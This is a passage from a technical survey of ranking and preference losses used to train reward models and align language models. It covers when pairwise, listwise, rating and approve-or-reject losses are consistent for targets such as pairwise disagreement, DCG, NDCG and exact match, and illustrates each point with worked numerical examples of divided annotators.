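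For nine responses, this takes a computer very little time. The bigger drawback for language models is that a pair model doesn't rate individual responses. Standard reinforcement learning needs a reward for each response, so the developer would have to switch to a method that uses pairwise preferences directly, such as the game-theoretic ones in the previous section.

### Aggregating before fitting

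Duchi and colleagues propose keeping the scores and changing the data. The developer collects many comparisons for the same prompt, works out each pair's net lead, and only then fits the scores. Each pair contributes one term, in the direction of the majority and weighted by the lead. For the first table, with ℓ as the logistic loss, this gives:

2 ℓ(s(A) − s(B)) + 10 ℓ(s(B) − s(C)) + 12 ℓ(s(A) − s(C))

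The ordinary logistic loss has 51 terms that favour A over B and 49 that favour B over A, which together keep the gap between their scores close to zero. Netting cancels the opposing terms and leaves only A's small lead. The netted loss approaches zero only when A scores well above B and B scores well above C, so training must find the right ordering. More generally, netting is consistent whenever the majority preferences have no cycle, even without the low-noise condition or equal counts. It would put blue first among the coloured items.

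This loss is better than the ordinary one at finding the ordering but much worse at recovering a utility, because the gaps between scores don't reflect how strongly annotators prefer one response to another. The logistic version has no term that shrinks the gaps, so minimizing it drives every gap towards infinity, including the one between A and B, which annotators prefer almost equally. A hinge version with a margin of 1 reaches zero loss with scores of 2, 1 and 0, or with any scores further apart in the same order.

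Netting doesn't solve the problem of cycles either. For the 100 annotators in the impossibility proof, the net leads are 25 for A over B, 25 for B over C and 50 for C over A. The logistic version scores C at 0.42, B at 0 and A at −0.42, which is the same wrong ordering as before.

It also needs repeated judgements of the same responses. Reward modelling usually has only one comparison per pair, in which case the pair's net lead is that comparison and the new loss is identical to the old one. Even with repeated judgements, the majority in a sample may be wrong. If 51% of annotators prefer A to B, most comparisons in a sample of 100 will favour B about 38% of the time.

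To get a guarantee from finite data, Duchi and colleagues average the loss over all groups of k judgements about the same query. This avoids splitting the judgements into groups arbitrarily. For a fixed class of models, k must grow with the size n of the whole dataset, but more slowly than the square root of n. There are too many groups to go through, so in practice the training algorithm samples them at random.

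They tested a version of this on web searches with about 100 results each. They generated between 200,000 and 1.6 million comparisons from a Bradley-Terry model and fitted linear scoring models with 136 features. One model used the pairwise logistic loss, and the others regressed on scores computed from groups of k comparisons. The target was a measure of search quality related to DCG. The logistic loss did better than regression when the groups were small, but regression did better with larger groups, and its advantage grew with the size of the dataset.

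This is only indirect evidence for the theory. A utility generated all the comparisons, so a flexible enough model trained with the logistic loss would also have found the right ordering. The advantage probably comes from how the two losses behave when a linear model can't fit the utility, which is a different problem from the inconsistency that Duchi and colleagues proved.

In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2025) extend the case for aggregation to a related target. To score response A, they calculate the fraction of each opponent's losses that were to A, then add up these fractions. With three or more responses, no convex loss trained on single comparisons is consistent for the order these scores give. Least squares on groups of comparisons is consistent, as long as each group contains at least as many comparisons as there are responses. The groups don't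 have to keep growing, because the fractions within a group are right on average, however small the group. But the method discards any group in which some response never lost, so if one response nearly always wins, most small groups will be discarded.

This target can also differ greatly from pairwise disagreement. In the first table, its values are 1.98 for A, 0.91 for C and 0.11 for B. B comes last mainly because annotators rarely compared it with anything. The ordering A, C, B contradicts 553 comparisons, more than the ordering from the logistic loss does.

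Cheng and Duchi also prove, more broadly, that almost any surrogate loss becomes consistent as the number of labels per example grows, if the developer combines each example's labels before training. The combined label is the one with the lowest total target loss against all the labels collected. For rankings, it is the ordering that contradicts the fewest of the annotators' comparisons, and the developer trains on it as if everyone had agreed. This works even when the majorities form a cycle, provided that one ordering is strictly best. It doesn't conflict with the impossibility theorem, which applies to training that averages the loss over individual annotators' judgements. Finding the best ordering is still NP-hard in general, but it is done before training and is easy for short lists.

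When annotators are closely divided, the number of labels needed becomes a serious obstacle. In the two-camp example, the aggregated ranking is that of whichever camp has more annotators in the sample. With five annotators per prompt, the 52% camp is the majority in the sample only 54% of the time, and it takes about 1,700 per prompt to get its ranking with 95% reliability. Cheng and Duchi also consider pooling labels from similar inputs, which would reduce the number needed for each prompt but assumes that people's preferences hardly change across those inputs. If the aggregation succeeds, the model trains on A over B over C as though annotators were unanimous, so its scores don't reflect the 48% who rank A last.

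## For which ranking goals does a utility exist, and which listwise losses reach it?

No convex loss on scores is consistent for pairwise disagreement, but some other ranking targets do have a consistent convex loss. Calauzènes and Usunier showed that these are exactly the targets that have a *utility function*. A utility function turns each annotator's judgement into a number for each response, such that sorting the responses by the average of these numbers over the annotators gives a best ordering for every possible population.

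When a utility exists for a ranking goal, least squares is enough to reach it. The developer trains each response's score towards numbers derived from the annotators' judgements, and with unlimited data and a flexible model the score converges to the average of those numbers. So no convex loss can reach a target that least squares can't. Calauzènes and Usunier conclude that arguments for more elaborate convex losses should be based on how much data they need, not on a better fit to a particular target.

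Discounted cumulative gain (DCG), the search measure behind LiPO-λ, shows why averaging can work. Each response has an average gain, which depends on its grades, and a weight that falls with its position. An ordering's average DCG is the sum of these gains multiplied by their weights. It is highest when responses are sorted from largest to smallest average gain, whatever the exact weights, as long as they keep falling.

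Spearman's rank correlation is similar. It penalises the squared difference between a response's position in the model's ranking and its position in the annotator's. When we expand the squares, the only part that depends on the model's ordering is the sum of each response's position times its average position among annotators. The best ordering therefore sorts responses by average position, or equivalently by Borda score. The all-pairs logistic loss also sorts by Borda score when annotators compare all pairs equally often, so it is consistent for this target.

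### A ring of orderings

Expected reciprocal rank (ERR) has no utility function. It models a reader who goes down the list and stops at each response with a probability that depends on its grade. ERR is the average of 1/k, where k is the position at which she stops. When the only grades are approval and rejection, she stops at an approved response half the time and never at a rejected one.

Suppose the grieving user could get one of two secular replies, S or T, or a religious reply, R. 60% of the annotators approve of S and T, and the other 40% approve only of R. The six orderings in the table form a ring, because swapping two adjacent replies turns each ordering into the next, and the last into the first.

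| Ordering | ERR |
| --- | --- |
| S, R, T | 0.450 |
| S, T, R | 0.442 |
| T, S, R | 0.442 |
| T, R, S | 0.450 |
| R, T, S | 0.400 |
| R, S, T | 0.400 |

R belongs in the middle, because after one secular reply, a religious one helps more readers than a second secular one. But S and T are equally popular, so any utility function would have to give them equal averages, and R's average can't fall between them.

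The two best orderings are also separated on the ring, because every route between them passes through worse orderings. Calauzènes and Usunier prove that a target has a utility function exactly when, for every population, we can get from any best ordering to any other by swapping adjacent responses without leaving the set of best orderings. One direction is easy to prove, but the converse is much harder. In the easy direction, sorting by averages is optimal, so the best orderings can differ only in how they arrange tied responses, which are always next to each other.

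Pairwise disagreement fails the same test, because the two best orderings in the previous section's impossibility proof are also separated on the ring.

### What goes wrong without a utility

Suppose T gradually becomes more popular than S across a series of similar prompts, and the best ordering switches from S, R, T to T, R, S. If the scores change gradually, S must fall past R and T must rise past it, so the model gives a worse ordering at some point in between. Only scores that jump can give the best ordering for every prompt. Calauzènes and Usunier show that every target without a utility function has cases like this, even when the annotators' preferences change smoothly. With a utility function, smoothly changing preferences always allow smoothly changing scores.

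Training can also get stuck at a suboptimal ordering. An ordering is a local minimum of the target loss if no swap of adjacent items lowers that loss, and without a utility function some local minima are worse than the best ordering. In simulations with ERR and eight items, nearly 70% of randomly drawn populations had several local minima, and some had as many as 23. With four items, a quarter of the suboptimal minima fell short of the best ordering by more than 10% of the gap between the best and worst orderings. Real annotators agree more than random populations do, so we can't infer from these figures how common the problem is in practice.

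A training loss can be consistent for any ranking target if it doesn't have to be convex. Calauzènes and Usunier draw a ranking from the Plackett-Luce model with the current scores and use the expected target loss of that ranking as the training loss. This loss approaches its minimum as the model puts all its probability on the best orderings. It doesn't recover utility differences, because the gaps between scores grow without limit when there is a single best ordering. For targets without a utility function, they prove that any consistent loss that is bounded and has bounded slope has bad valleys for some populations. In their simulations, gradient descent sometimes ended up in one.

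### Which targets have a utility

| Target | What one annotator's judgement contributes to a response's utility |
| --- | --- |
| DCG | 2^grade − 1 |
| Normalised DCG (NDCG) | The same, divided by the highest DCG possible with that annotator's grades |
| Precision in the top K | 1 if approved, 0 if not |
| Spearman's rank correlation | The number of responses ranked below it |
| Average precision | None exists |
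| ERR | None exists |
| Pairwise disagreement | None exists |

Normalisation changes how much each annotator counts. Suppose 60% of annotators give A a grade of 1, 40% give B a grade of 2, and all other grades are 0. A grade of 1 has a gain of 1 and a grade of 2 has a gain of 3, so the average gains are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, and DCG favours B. NDCG divides the second group's gains by a number three times as large as the first group's, which puts A ahead by 0.6 to 0.4. Duchi and colleagues prove that a loss is consistent for NDCG if and only if it preserves the order of these averaged normalised gains. *A General Theory for Structured Prediction with Smooth Convex Surrogates* (2019) derives the same sorting rule from a wider theory of prediction problems.

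No utility exists for average precision or ERR, because both depend on how diverse the top of the list is, which a fixed value per item can't express. Diversity near the top raises ERR and lowers average precision, which takes, for each approved item, the share of items at or above its position that are approved, and then averages these shares. *Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision* (Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2011) considers four items, where half the annotators approve only the first two and half only the last two. By symmetry, a utility function would give all four items the same average value, so every ordering would be equally good. But alternating between the two pairs gives an ERR of 0.448 and an average precision of 0.667, while keeping each pair together gives an ERR of 0.427 and an average precision of 0.708.

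Calauzènes and Usunier also give a formula that produces a utility function for the target loss whenever one exists. For each annotator's judgement, a response's utility is the negative of the sum of the target loss over all orderings that put that response first.

For pairwise disagreement with full rankings, the formula gives the Borda score, up to a constant and a change of scale. The coloured items from earlier sections show that sorting by Borda score can miss the best ordering, so pairwise disagreement has no utility function even if every annotator ranks every item. If annotators only approve or reject items, pairwise disagreement does have a utility function, the share of annotators who approve. Whether a utility function exists depends on the judgements collected as well as on the target.

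### The utility belongs to the target

A utility function in this sense needn't be anything the annotators hold. In the two-camp example, give each annotator's first choice a grade of 2, the second a grade of 1 and the third a grade of 0. The developer still has to choose how much gain each grade is worth:

| Gains for grades 2, 1, 0 | Average for A | Average for B | Average for C | Best ordering |
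| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear: 2, 1, 0 | 1.04 | 1 | 0.96 | A, B, C |
| Exponential: 3, 1, 0 | 1.56 | 1 | 1.44 | A, C, B |
| Square root: 1.41, 1, 0 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.68 | B, A, C |

With identical rankings, the compromise response B can come first, second or last, depending on the ratio of the gain from a first choice to the gain from a second choice. B comes first if the ratio is below 1.92, second if it is between 1.92 and 2.08, and last if it is above 2.08. Nobody asked the annotators about this ratio, but an 8% change in it is enough to move B from first to last.

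All three rows have a consistent convex loss, so consistency doesn't help us choose between them. The averages would represent how much the annotators value the responses only if the gains matched the annotators' real utilities, and we can't check this from rankings. The exponential gains in the usual definition of DCG are a convention from web search, where they give extra weight to highly relevant pages.

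### What the Plackett-Luce loss is consistent for

In information retrieval, training on the Plackett-Luce likelihood is called ListMLE. In *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008) proved that ListMLE is consistent for *exact match* if the data meet a certain condition. Under exact match, a ranking is wrong unless it is identical to the annotator's whole ranking, so the best ordering is the most common one.

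No convex loss can reach this target for every population. If the two camps were the same size, the rankings A, B, C and C, B, A would tie for best, and they lie on opposite sides of the ring.

Xia and colleagues therefore require the population to be *order-preserving*. When two responses are neighbours in the best ordering, any ranking that puts the better one higher must be more common than the same ranking with those two swapped. Under this condition, they prove that the Plackett-Luce loss finds the most common ranking. A population that follows a Plackett-Luce model with distinct utilities satisfies the condition.

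The two-camp example violates this condition. A is above B in the most common ranking, so C, A, B should be more common than C, B, A, but no annotator gives C, A, B and 48% give C, B, A. The Plackett-Luce loss ranks the responses B, A, C, which matches no annotator's ranking, so its exact-match accuracy is zero.

Buffoni and colleagues show that when the condition holds, sorting by Borda score also gives the most common ranking. The all-pairs logistic loss would then find the same ordering, so the guarantee covers only cases where the two losses agree. A developer can't use it to choose between them when they disagree.

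When all three scores are equal, the Plackett-Luce loss is equivalent to a choice of gains. Each ranking pushes its first response up by 0.67, its second up by 0.17 and its third down by 0.83. Adding 0.83 to each gives gains of 1.5, 1 and 0. When a population is nearly tied, the loss therefore sorts as if a first choice were worth 1.5 times a second choice. This is below the threshold of 1.92, so B comes first. If we instead build the rankings from worst to best, the gains are 1.5, 0.5 and 0, which are half the exponential gains, and B comes last. These equivalences hold only near a tie, so neither set of gains is a utility function that the loss follows for all populations.

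Xia and colleagues tested ListMLE on synthetic lists of 15 points whose order came from a known score with very little noise. It ranked 92% of test lists exactly right. ListNet and RankCosine, two other listwise methods, first need a rule for converting positions into numbers. Depending on the rule, ListNet got 77% to 92% right and RankCosine 5% to 92%. ListMLE has the practical advantage of not needing such a rule. Because the lists had almost no noise, the experiment doesn't show how the methods perform when annotators disagree.

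Exact match also penalizes a swap at the bottom of the list as much as a complete reversal. *Statistical Consistency of Top-k Ranking*, a later paper by Xia, Liu and Li, considers only the top k positions. It gives conditions under which listwise losses are consistent for this target and modifies existing losses to meet them.

### Losses for DCG and NDCG

*On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods* (Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang, 2011) found that several common losses are inconsistent for NDCG. *Online Learning to Rank with Top-k Feedback* (Chaudhuri and Tewari, 2016) restates the test for consistency. For every population, the scores that minimise the loss must be an order-preserving transformation of the averaged normalised gains. The paper lists squared error on the raw grades, the pairwise hinge loss and ListNet as losses that fail this test.

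The squared error fails because it is trained on the grades. On the two-camp grades, it returns averages of 1.04, 1 and 0.96 for A, B and C, so it ranks them A, B, C, but NDCG with exponential gains requires A, C, B. Training on the normalised gains instead fixes this.

ListNet's failure and its repair are easiest to see from a general form of the softmax loss:

−(sum over responses of w × log(softmax probability of the response))

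Here each annotator's judgement determines a weight w for each response, and the model's scores determine the softmax probabilities. The expected loss is lowest when these probabilities are proportional to the average weights. The model therefore sorts responses by average weight, so the developer's choice of weights determines the utility.

| Loss | Weights for grades 2, 1, 0 |
| --- | --- |
| Best-of-three softmax | 1, 0, 0 |
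| ListNet | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| Repaired for NDCG | Proportional to 3, 1, 0 |

ListNet computes its weights by applying a softmax to the grades, which gives first choices slightly too much weight for NDCG. Suppose 30% of annotators rank A over B over C and 70% rank C over B over A. The average exponential gains are 2.1 for C, 1 for B and 0.9 for A, so the order C, B, A maximizes NDCG. ListNet's average weights are 0.49 for C, 0.26 for A and 0.24 for B, so it ranks A above B.

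The best-of-three softmax also ranks responses by the share of annotators who choose each one first, so it is consistent for the simple goal of putting the most frequent first choice on top.

*NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (2025) replaces the softmax loss with a squared approximation and proves that the approximation is consistent for DCG. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) notes that under a slightly stronger definition of consistency, every NDCG-consistent loss is a Bregman distance, such as squared error or Kullback-Leibler divergence.

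Buffoni and colleagues propose a pairwise alternative that compares each pair of responses in both directions and weights each comparison by the utility of the response treated as the winner. If an annotator ranks A over B over C and gains are exponential, "A beats B" gets weight 3 and "B beats A" gets weight 1. They prove that this method is consistent for convex pairwise losses that become flat beyond some margin.

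Calauzènes and Usunier also list a logistic version. At its minimum, the log-odds for each pair equal the log of the ratio of the two average utilities. These log-odds always add up to zero around a loop, so a Bradley-Terry model fits them perfectly, with scores equal to the logs of the average utilities. In the two-camp example, the scores are 0.44 for A, 0.36 for C and 0 for B. No Bradley-Terry utility fits the rankings themselves, so the perfect fit comes from the weights the developer put in.

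Repairing a loss brings only a small improvement in practice. Ravikumar and colleagues report that it improved listwise methods on real search data. Buffoni and colleagues trained linear models on Yahoo search results, with about 25 documents per query, and measured NDCG:

| Pairwise loss | NDCG |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.8332 |
| Consistent for NDCG | 0.8374 |
| Ordinary, normalised per query and weighted by gain differences | 0.8376 |
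| Consistent for DCG, normalised per query | 0.8370 |

The consistent losses beat the ordinary one by about 0.4 percentage points, but simple weighting did equally well without a proof of consistency.

### Losses weighted by the ranking measure

LiPO-λ, the loss for language models described earlier, also weights pairs by their difference in gain. The convex theory doesn't cover it, because its weights change with the model's current ranking.

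With only two responses, gain weighting gives the higher score to the one with the higher average gain, because the total weight on "A beats B" minus the total weight on "B beats A" equals A's average gain minus B's. With three responses, it can fail. Suppose 52% of annotators give labels that correspond to gains of 1, 0.5 and 0 for A, B and C, while the other 48% give labels that correspond to gains of 0, 0.5 and 0.25. The averages are 0.52, 0.50 and 0.12, so A should come first. But if training treats the weights as constants at each step, LiPO-λ converges to scores of 2.70 for A, 2.85 for B and 0 for C. The weights from direct comparisons of A and B almost cancel, so the comparisons with C have a large effect on their order. Everyone prefers B to C, but nearly half the annotators prefer C to A, which raises B's score above A's.

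This failure requires conflicting labels for the same responses. LiPO-λ mostly used one label per response, from a single ranking model. Those labels cannot conflict, and the loss approaches zero only when the scores sort the responses by label.

But that changes the target, because those labels are in effect Borda scores, which average over annotators before the gains are applied. In the two-camp example, no increasing gain function can change the order of the Borda scores, so the result is A, B, C. Applying exponential gains to each annotator's grades and then averaging gives A, C, B, although both goals can be called "DCG".

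An inconsistent loss may still get close to the best ordering. In *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018) study convex losses that guarantee a result within a fixed distance of the best achievable one, including for average precision. They find that accepting this gap can sometimes make learning faster. Consistency is also a stronger guarantee than a developer needs, because it covers every possible population and not only her annotators.

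### Losses against targets

In the table below, "yes" means the loss is consistent for every population, assuming that annotators judge all the responses and, for pairwise losses, that every pair has equal weight. "Conditional" means the proof relies on Xia and colleagues' order-preserving condition. DCG uses exponential gains, and "top choice" means ranking first the response most often chosen first.

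| Loss | Pairwise disagreement | Spearman | DCG | Exact match | Top choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic, all pairs | Only if low-noise | Yes | No | Conditional | No |
| Plackett-Luce (ListMLE) | No | No | No | Conditional | No |
| Best-of-K softmax | No | No | No | Conditional | Yes |
| LiPO-λ, labels from individual annotators | No | No | No | Unproved | No |
| Regression on the target's utility | No utility exists | Yes | Yes | No utility exists | Yes |
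| Smoothed target loss (not convex) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

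## What do ratings and approve-or-reject labels recover?

A ranking doesn't show how much more an annotator likes her first choice than her second, so the developer in the previous section had to choose a gain for each position. With ratings, annotators supply these numbers themselves.

A model trained on ratings with squared error converges to each response's mean rating. Suppose the annotators in the two-camp example rate from 0 to 10, and everyone gives her first choice 10 and her last choice 0:

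| Rating of second choice | Mean for A | Mean for B | Mean for C | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 5.2 | 6 | 4.8 | B, A, C |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4 | 4.8 | A, C, B |

The rankings are the same in both rows, so no loss that uses only rankings can distinguish these populations.

The usual choice for approve-or-reject labels is logistic regression. The loss is log(1 + exp(−s)) if the annotator approves a response with score s, and log(1 + exp(s)) if she rejects it. If a share q of annotators approve, the expected loss is lowest at s = log(q/(1 − q)), the log-odds of approval. This is the same calculation as the earlier one for a single pair, with the other response's score set to zero.

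The loss is minimized separately for each response, so there is no loop condition to satisfy. Every population has mean ratings and approval rates, even one whose majority preferences form a cycle, so a perfect fit is not evidence of a shared utility. But unlike comparisons, these labels show whether people like or dislike all the responses to a prompt.

### When annotators use the scale differently

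If everyone converts utility into points by the same linear rule, a response's mean rating is the annotators' average utility for it, up to an additive constant and a choice of unit. (Whether to maximise average utility when people disagree is a separate question.) An annotator who adds two points to every rating does no harm if she rates all the responses, because every mean rises equally. If she rates only C, C gains an advantage unrelated to its quality.

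A more serious problem arises if some people use less of the scale than others. In the first row of the table, suppose the 48% who prefer C avoid extremes and rate C, B and A at 6, 5.2 and 4 instead of 10, 6 and 0. The means become 7.1 for A, 5.6 for B and 2.9 for C. B drops from first to second although nobody's preferences have changed. The developer can rescale each annotator's ratings to the same spread, but then someone who hardly cares counts as much as someone who cares a great deal.

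The points on a scale may also be unequally spaced. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) argue that a response rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully a fifth as good as one rated 5. They suggest asking labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with another. Five labelers did this for over 25,000 pairs, which took them roughly 6–10% longer than just picking the better response. The training loss is the squared difference between the stated amount and the gap between the two responses' scores, so each gap converges to the mean amount stated for that pair.

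Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only comparisons can always find the best model, because comparisons don't show whether correcting dangerous medical advice on one prompt is worth more than slightly better wording on two others. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the dollar amounts labelers said they would pay predicted those amounts with 56% less squared error than a DPO model trained on comparisons. Part of that advantage may come from units, because the first model learned to predict dollar amounts, while the unit of DPO's scores depends on the noise in people's choices. The labelers never paid anything, and training on these amounts assumes that an extra dollar is always worth the same.

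### The cost of unknown thresholds

The problem with approvals is that some annotators are stricter than others. Suppose all annotators agree on every response's utility, and each approves the responses whose utility is above her own threshold. A response's approval rate is then the share of annotators whose threshold is below its utility.

If the thresholds follow a standard logistic distribution around some average, the log-odds of approval equal the utility minus that average, so logistic regression recovers the utility differences exactly. For example, if A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and the average threshold is 1, their approval rates are 73%, 50% and 27%, which give scores of 1, 0 and −1. If the thresholds are spread evenly over the range of possible utilities, the approval rate is the utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Any other known distribution allows a similar conversion,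 as long as the thresholds cover the whole range. If the distribution is unknown, approvals reveal at most the order of the utilities, and may not reveal even that. If every annotator has a threshold of 1.5, they all approve A and reject B and C, so the data don't show that B is better than C.

Villemaud, Sankagiri and Grossglauser (2025), in *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings*, calculate how many annotators are needed to rank items when the thresholds are unknown but annotators agree on the order and never make mistakes. To separate two items, a developer needs an annotator whose threshold lies between them. If the utilities are random, the expected number of annotators needed for a perfect ranking is infinite, even with two items, because the items can be arbitrarily close. A nearly perfect ranking of n items takes a number of annotators proportional to n², whereas about n log n comparisons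 are enough to sort the items completely. If almost all the items lie in one half of the range but the thresholds are spread over all of it, the same accuracy takes about twice as many annotators.

The calculation overstates the practical advantage of comparisons because it assumes that anyone can order two items correctly, however similar. Real annotators often disagree about similar responses, and a developer loses little by ranking two responses of nearly equal utility in the wrong order.

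### Ordering pairs without comparing them

If only the order of responses matters, approvals can be used to learn it with a loss on one response at a time. *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization* (Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier, 2012) studies how to rank the labels that might apply to an item, such as the topics of a document. When the same approach is used to rank responses, the target loss is the pairwise disagreement between the ranking and the annotators' approvals. The usual pairwise losses are inconsistent for this target, but the logistic loss on individual responses is consistent.

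The proof rests on a simple identity. Annotators who approve A and reject B count in favour of ranking A first, and those who do the reverse count against it. Adding the annotators who approve both to each group doesn't change the difference:

P(A approved, B rejected) − P(A rejected, B approved) = P(A approved) − P(B approved)

Sorting responses by approval rate is therefore best for every pair at once, so the approval rate is a utility function for this target. The log-odds of approval give the same order.

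The pairwise loss fails, for example, when 51 of 100 annotators approve only A, 44 approve B and C, and 5 approve only B. The approval rates are 51% for A, 49% for B and 44% for C, so the best ordering is A, B, C, which makes 93 mistakes. The pairwise logistic loss gives scores of 0.28 for B, 0.24 for A and 0 for C. This produces the ordering B, A, C, which makes 95 mistakes. Only five annotators distinguish B from C, but all five favour B, which is enough to lift its score above A's. The pairwise loss would have found the right order if approvals of different responses were independent, but here annotators approve C only together with B.

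The guarantee requires every annotator to judge all the responses and to use only two grades. With three grades, annotators can fully rank three responses, and the impossibility theorem for pairwise disagreement applies again. The developer may weight annotators differently if the weights are bounded and the training loss uses the same weights.

In practice the advantage is small. In simulations with dependent labels, Dembczyński and colleagues found that the one-at-a-time logistic loss was slightly but consistently better than the pairwise one. It was better on three of five real datasets. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) offer a possible explanation in *Rethinking and Reweighting the Univariate Losses for Multi-Label Ranking*. With finite data, the error bound for the consistent loss grows in proportion to the number of labels, while the bound for the inconsistent pairwise loss grows only with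 the square root of that number. These are upper limits on the error, so they don't establish which loss is more accurate on a given dataset.

### What KTO converges to

Unlike the logistic loss, KTO's loss levels off at both ends. Suppose a share q of annotators approves a response with score s. With the reference point z₀ held fixed, the expected loss is, up to a constant:

((1 − q)λ_U − qλ_D) × σ(s − z₀)

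The function σ rises steadily from 0 to 1, so no finite score minimises this loss. If the two λs are equal, the score rises without limit when more than half of annotators approve and falls without limit when fewer than half do. The scores of responses with 51% and 99% approval both rise, though the second rises faster. In the limit, the scores depend only on whether the approval rate is above or below a cutoff of λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U). *KTO* recommends setting the λs so that approvals and rejections have roughly equal total weight, or slightly more weight on approvals. If the total weights are exactly equal, the cutoff is the overall approval rate in the dataset.

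In a language model, the scores can't all rise, because the probabilities of the responses must sum to 1. In the two-camp example, with ratings of 10, 6 and 0 and annotators' thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 10, 52% of annotators approve of A, 60% of B and 48% of C. If the responses start out equally likely and get the same number of labels, KTO with equal λs and its usual β of 0.1 converges to probabilities of about 17% for A, 83% for B and 0% for C, even though nearly half of annotators approve of C. The probabilities of A and B are nearly proportional to their approvals minus rejections, which are 4 and 20 percentage points.

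The reference point, z₀, hardly affects this limit, but it does affect training. KTO pushes hardest on responses whose scores are near z₀, so examples that look very easy or very hard have little effect. This helps if the hard examples are mislabelled but hurts if they are labelled correctly. In principle, z₀ measures how far the model has drifted from its reference model. Computing it exactly is slow, so the standard implementation estimates it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. All the examples in the batch share this estimate, so it can't adjust for a prompt whose responses are all good. Fixing z₀ at zero lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, and by 3.6 on BBH, a set of harder reasoning tasks.

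Replacing KTO's loss with the logistic loss makes the score converge to z₀ plus the log-odds of approval, which is a utility under the threshold conditions above, but it lowered accuracy by 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH. So a loss that recovers less about utility can produce a model that does better on benchmarks. The experiment's labels came from splitting comparisons, with each winner treated as approved and each loser as rejected, rather than from real approvals. A response's "approval rate" is then its chance of winning a comparison, which is its Borda score if all pairs are equally common. These labels contain no more information about intensity than the original comparisons.

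The reference point matters more for the logistic loss. If most annotators approve every response to a prompt, all the log-odds are positive, but a language model can't make every response more likely than before. In *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) therefore subtract from every score the midpoint between the average scores of approved and rejected responses. This improved the logistic loss's performance to roughly that of DPO on two preference datasets.

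Jung and colleagues also consider a chatbot that is good at writing but bad at coding, so its approvals come mostly from writing prompts and its rejections mostly from coding prompts. They reweight the rejections to match the mix of prompts among the approvals. This in effect subtracts each prompt's overall log-odds of approval, so the score measures how a response compares with other responses to the same prompt.

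Higuchi and Suzuki (2025), in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*, object that KTO's guarantees depend on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. Their method makes the language model converge to the distribution of approved responses, in which each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times its approval rate. In the example above, this gives about 33% for A, 38% for B and 30% for C. Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, point out that a change made to stabilise training removes the guarantee from the practical version of this method, and they propose a stable version that keeps it.

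Both methods assume that the overall approval rate is the same for every prompt, which is false in the writing and coding example. Both papers also define "true human preference" as the distribution of approved responses. By that definition, a common response that people barely accept can rank above a rare one they love.

### Ratings and rankings of the same responses

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and, separately, pairwise choices for the same responses. They report that the two disagree about 60% of the time, but most of the disagreement involves ties. For 500 comparisons by human annotators, the results were:

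| Ratings and choices | Share of comparisons |
| --- | --- |
| Same result | 40.6% |
| Tied ratings, but a clear choice | 27.5% |
| Different ratings, but a tied choice | 17.5% |
| Opposite preferences | 14.2% |

Bansal and colleagues also found that one annotator's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, giving half credit when only one side declared a tie. By the same rule, ratings and choices agree 63.1% of the time, so asking for ratings instead of choices may cause no more disagreement than switching annotators. One annotator's rating differed from the average of three others by about 1.1 points.

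The most informative format depends on the purpose. Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019), in *Simple Surveys*, asked people about the safety of streets, the appeal of artworks and the funniness of animal clips, with 100 items in each category. Ratings on a continuous slider best predicted an individual's later choices but took 40–80% longer than the other formats. Yes-or-no answers best predicted the group's overall judgements, while pairwise comparisons predicted them poorly. Each person's training data covered only 80 of the 4,950 possible pairs in a category. Comparisons should do better on the short lists that annotators of language models see.

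Bansal and colleagues used labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo to train one reward model on ratings and another on pairwise choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. When human evaluators made pairwise choices, picking with the ratings model raised the win rate against a fixed competitor by 5.3 percentage points, and picking with the choices model raised it by 11.2. When evaluators gave ratings, the gains were 5.0 and 4.3 points, respectively. Both times, the gain was larger for the reward model trained on the kind of label the evaluators gave, although the 0.7-point difference under ratings is too small to mean much.

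## Do the guarantees hold for neural networks?

The consistency results in the previous sections allow the score to be any function of the prompt and the response, but a neural network can't represent every function. For instance, if its weights have a maximum size, it must give nearly identical scores to nearly identical responses. Even with unlimited data, it might never reach the scores that the theorems assume.

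### Consistency within a class of models

Mohri and Zhong use a definition of consistency for a fixed class of models, such as all the possible settings of one network's weights. Suppose the best model in the class puts 20% of pairs in the wrong order and the trained model 25%. The trained model's *excess ranking error* is then 5 percentage points. Its *excess loss* is its surrogate loss minus the lowest surrogate loss in the class. A surrogate loss is consistent within the class if, for every data distribution and every model in the class:

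excess ranking error + M ≤ Γ(excess loss + M′)

Γ is a function that starts at zero and never decreases. M is a correction to the ranking error, and M′ is a correction to the surrogate loss. Each is the lowest average a single model can achieve over all pairs, minus the lowest average possible if a different model could be used for each pair.

For the logistic loss, M′ is positive whenever no Bradley-Terry utility fits the preferences, even if the class contains every possible scoring function. The bound therefore allows some ranking error at zero excess loss and doesn't rule out the failure on the coloured items.

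### A bound that guarantees nothing

Mohri and Zhong prove that for some classes of models, only a useless Γ satisfies the definition. They assume that the class includes a model that scores all responses equally, and that for any pair of responses, some model in the class gets the order right. They also assume that for any gap, however small, there is a pair whose scores differ by no more than that gap under every model in the class. Γ must then be at least 1 everywhere, and since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is vacuous. The theorem covers the logistic loss, the hinge loss and any other continuous loss that never rises as the preferred response's lead grows.

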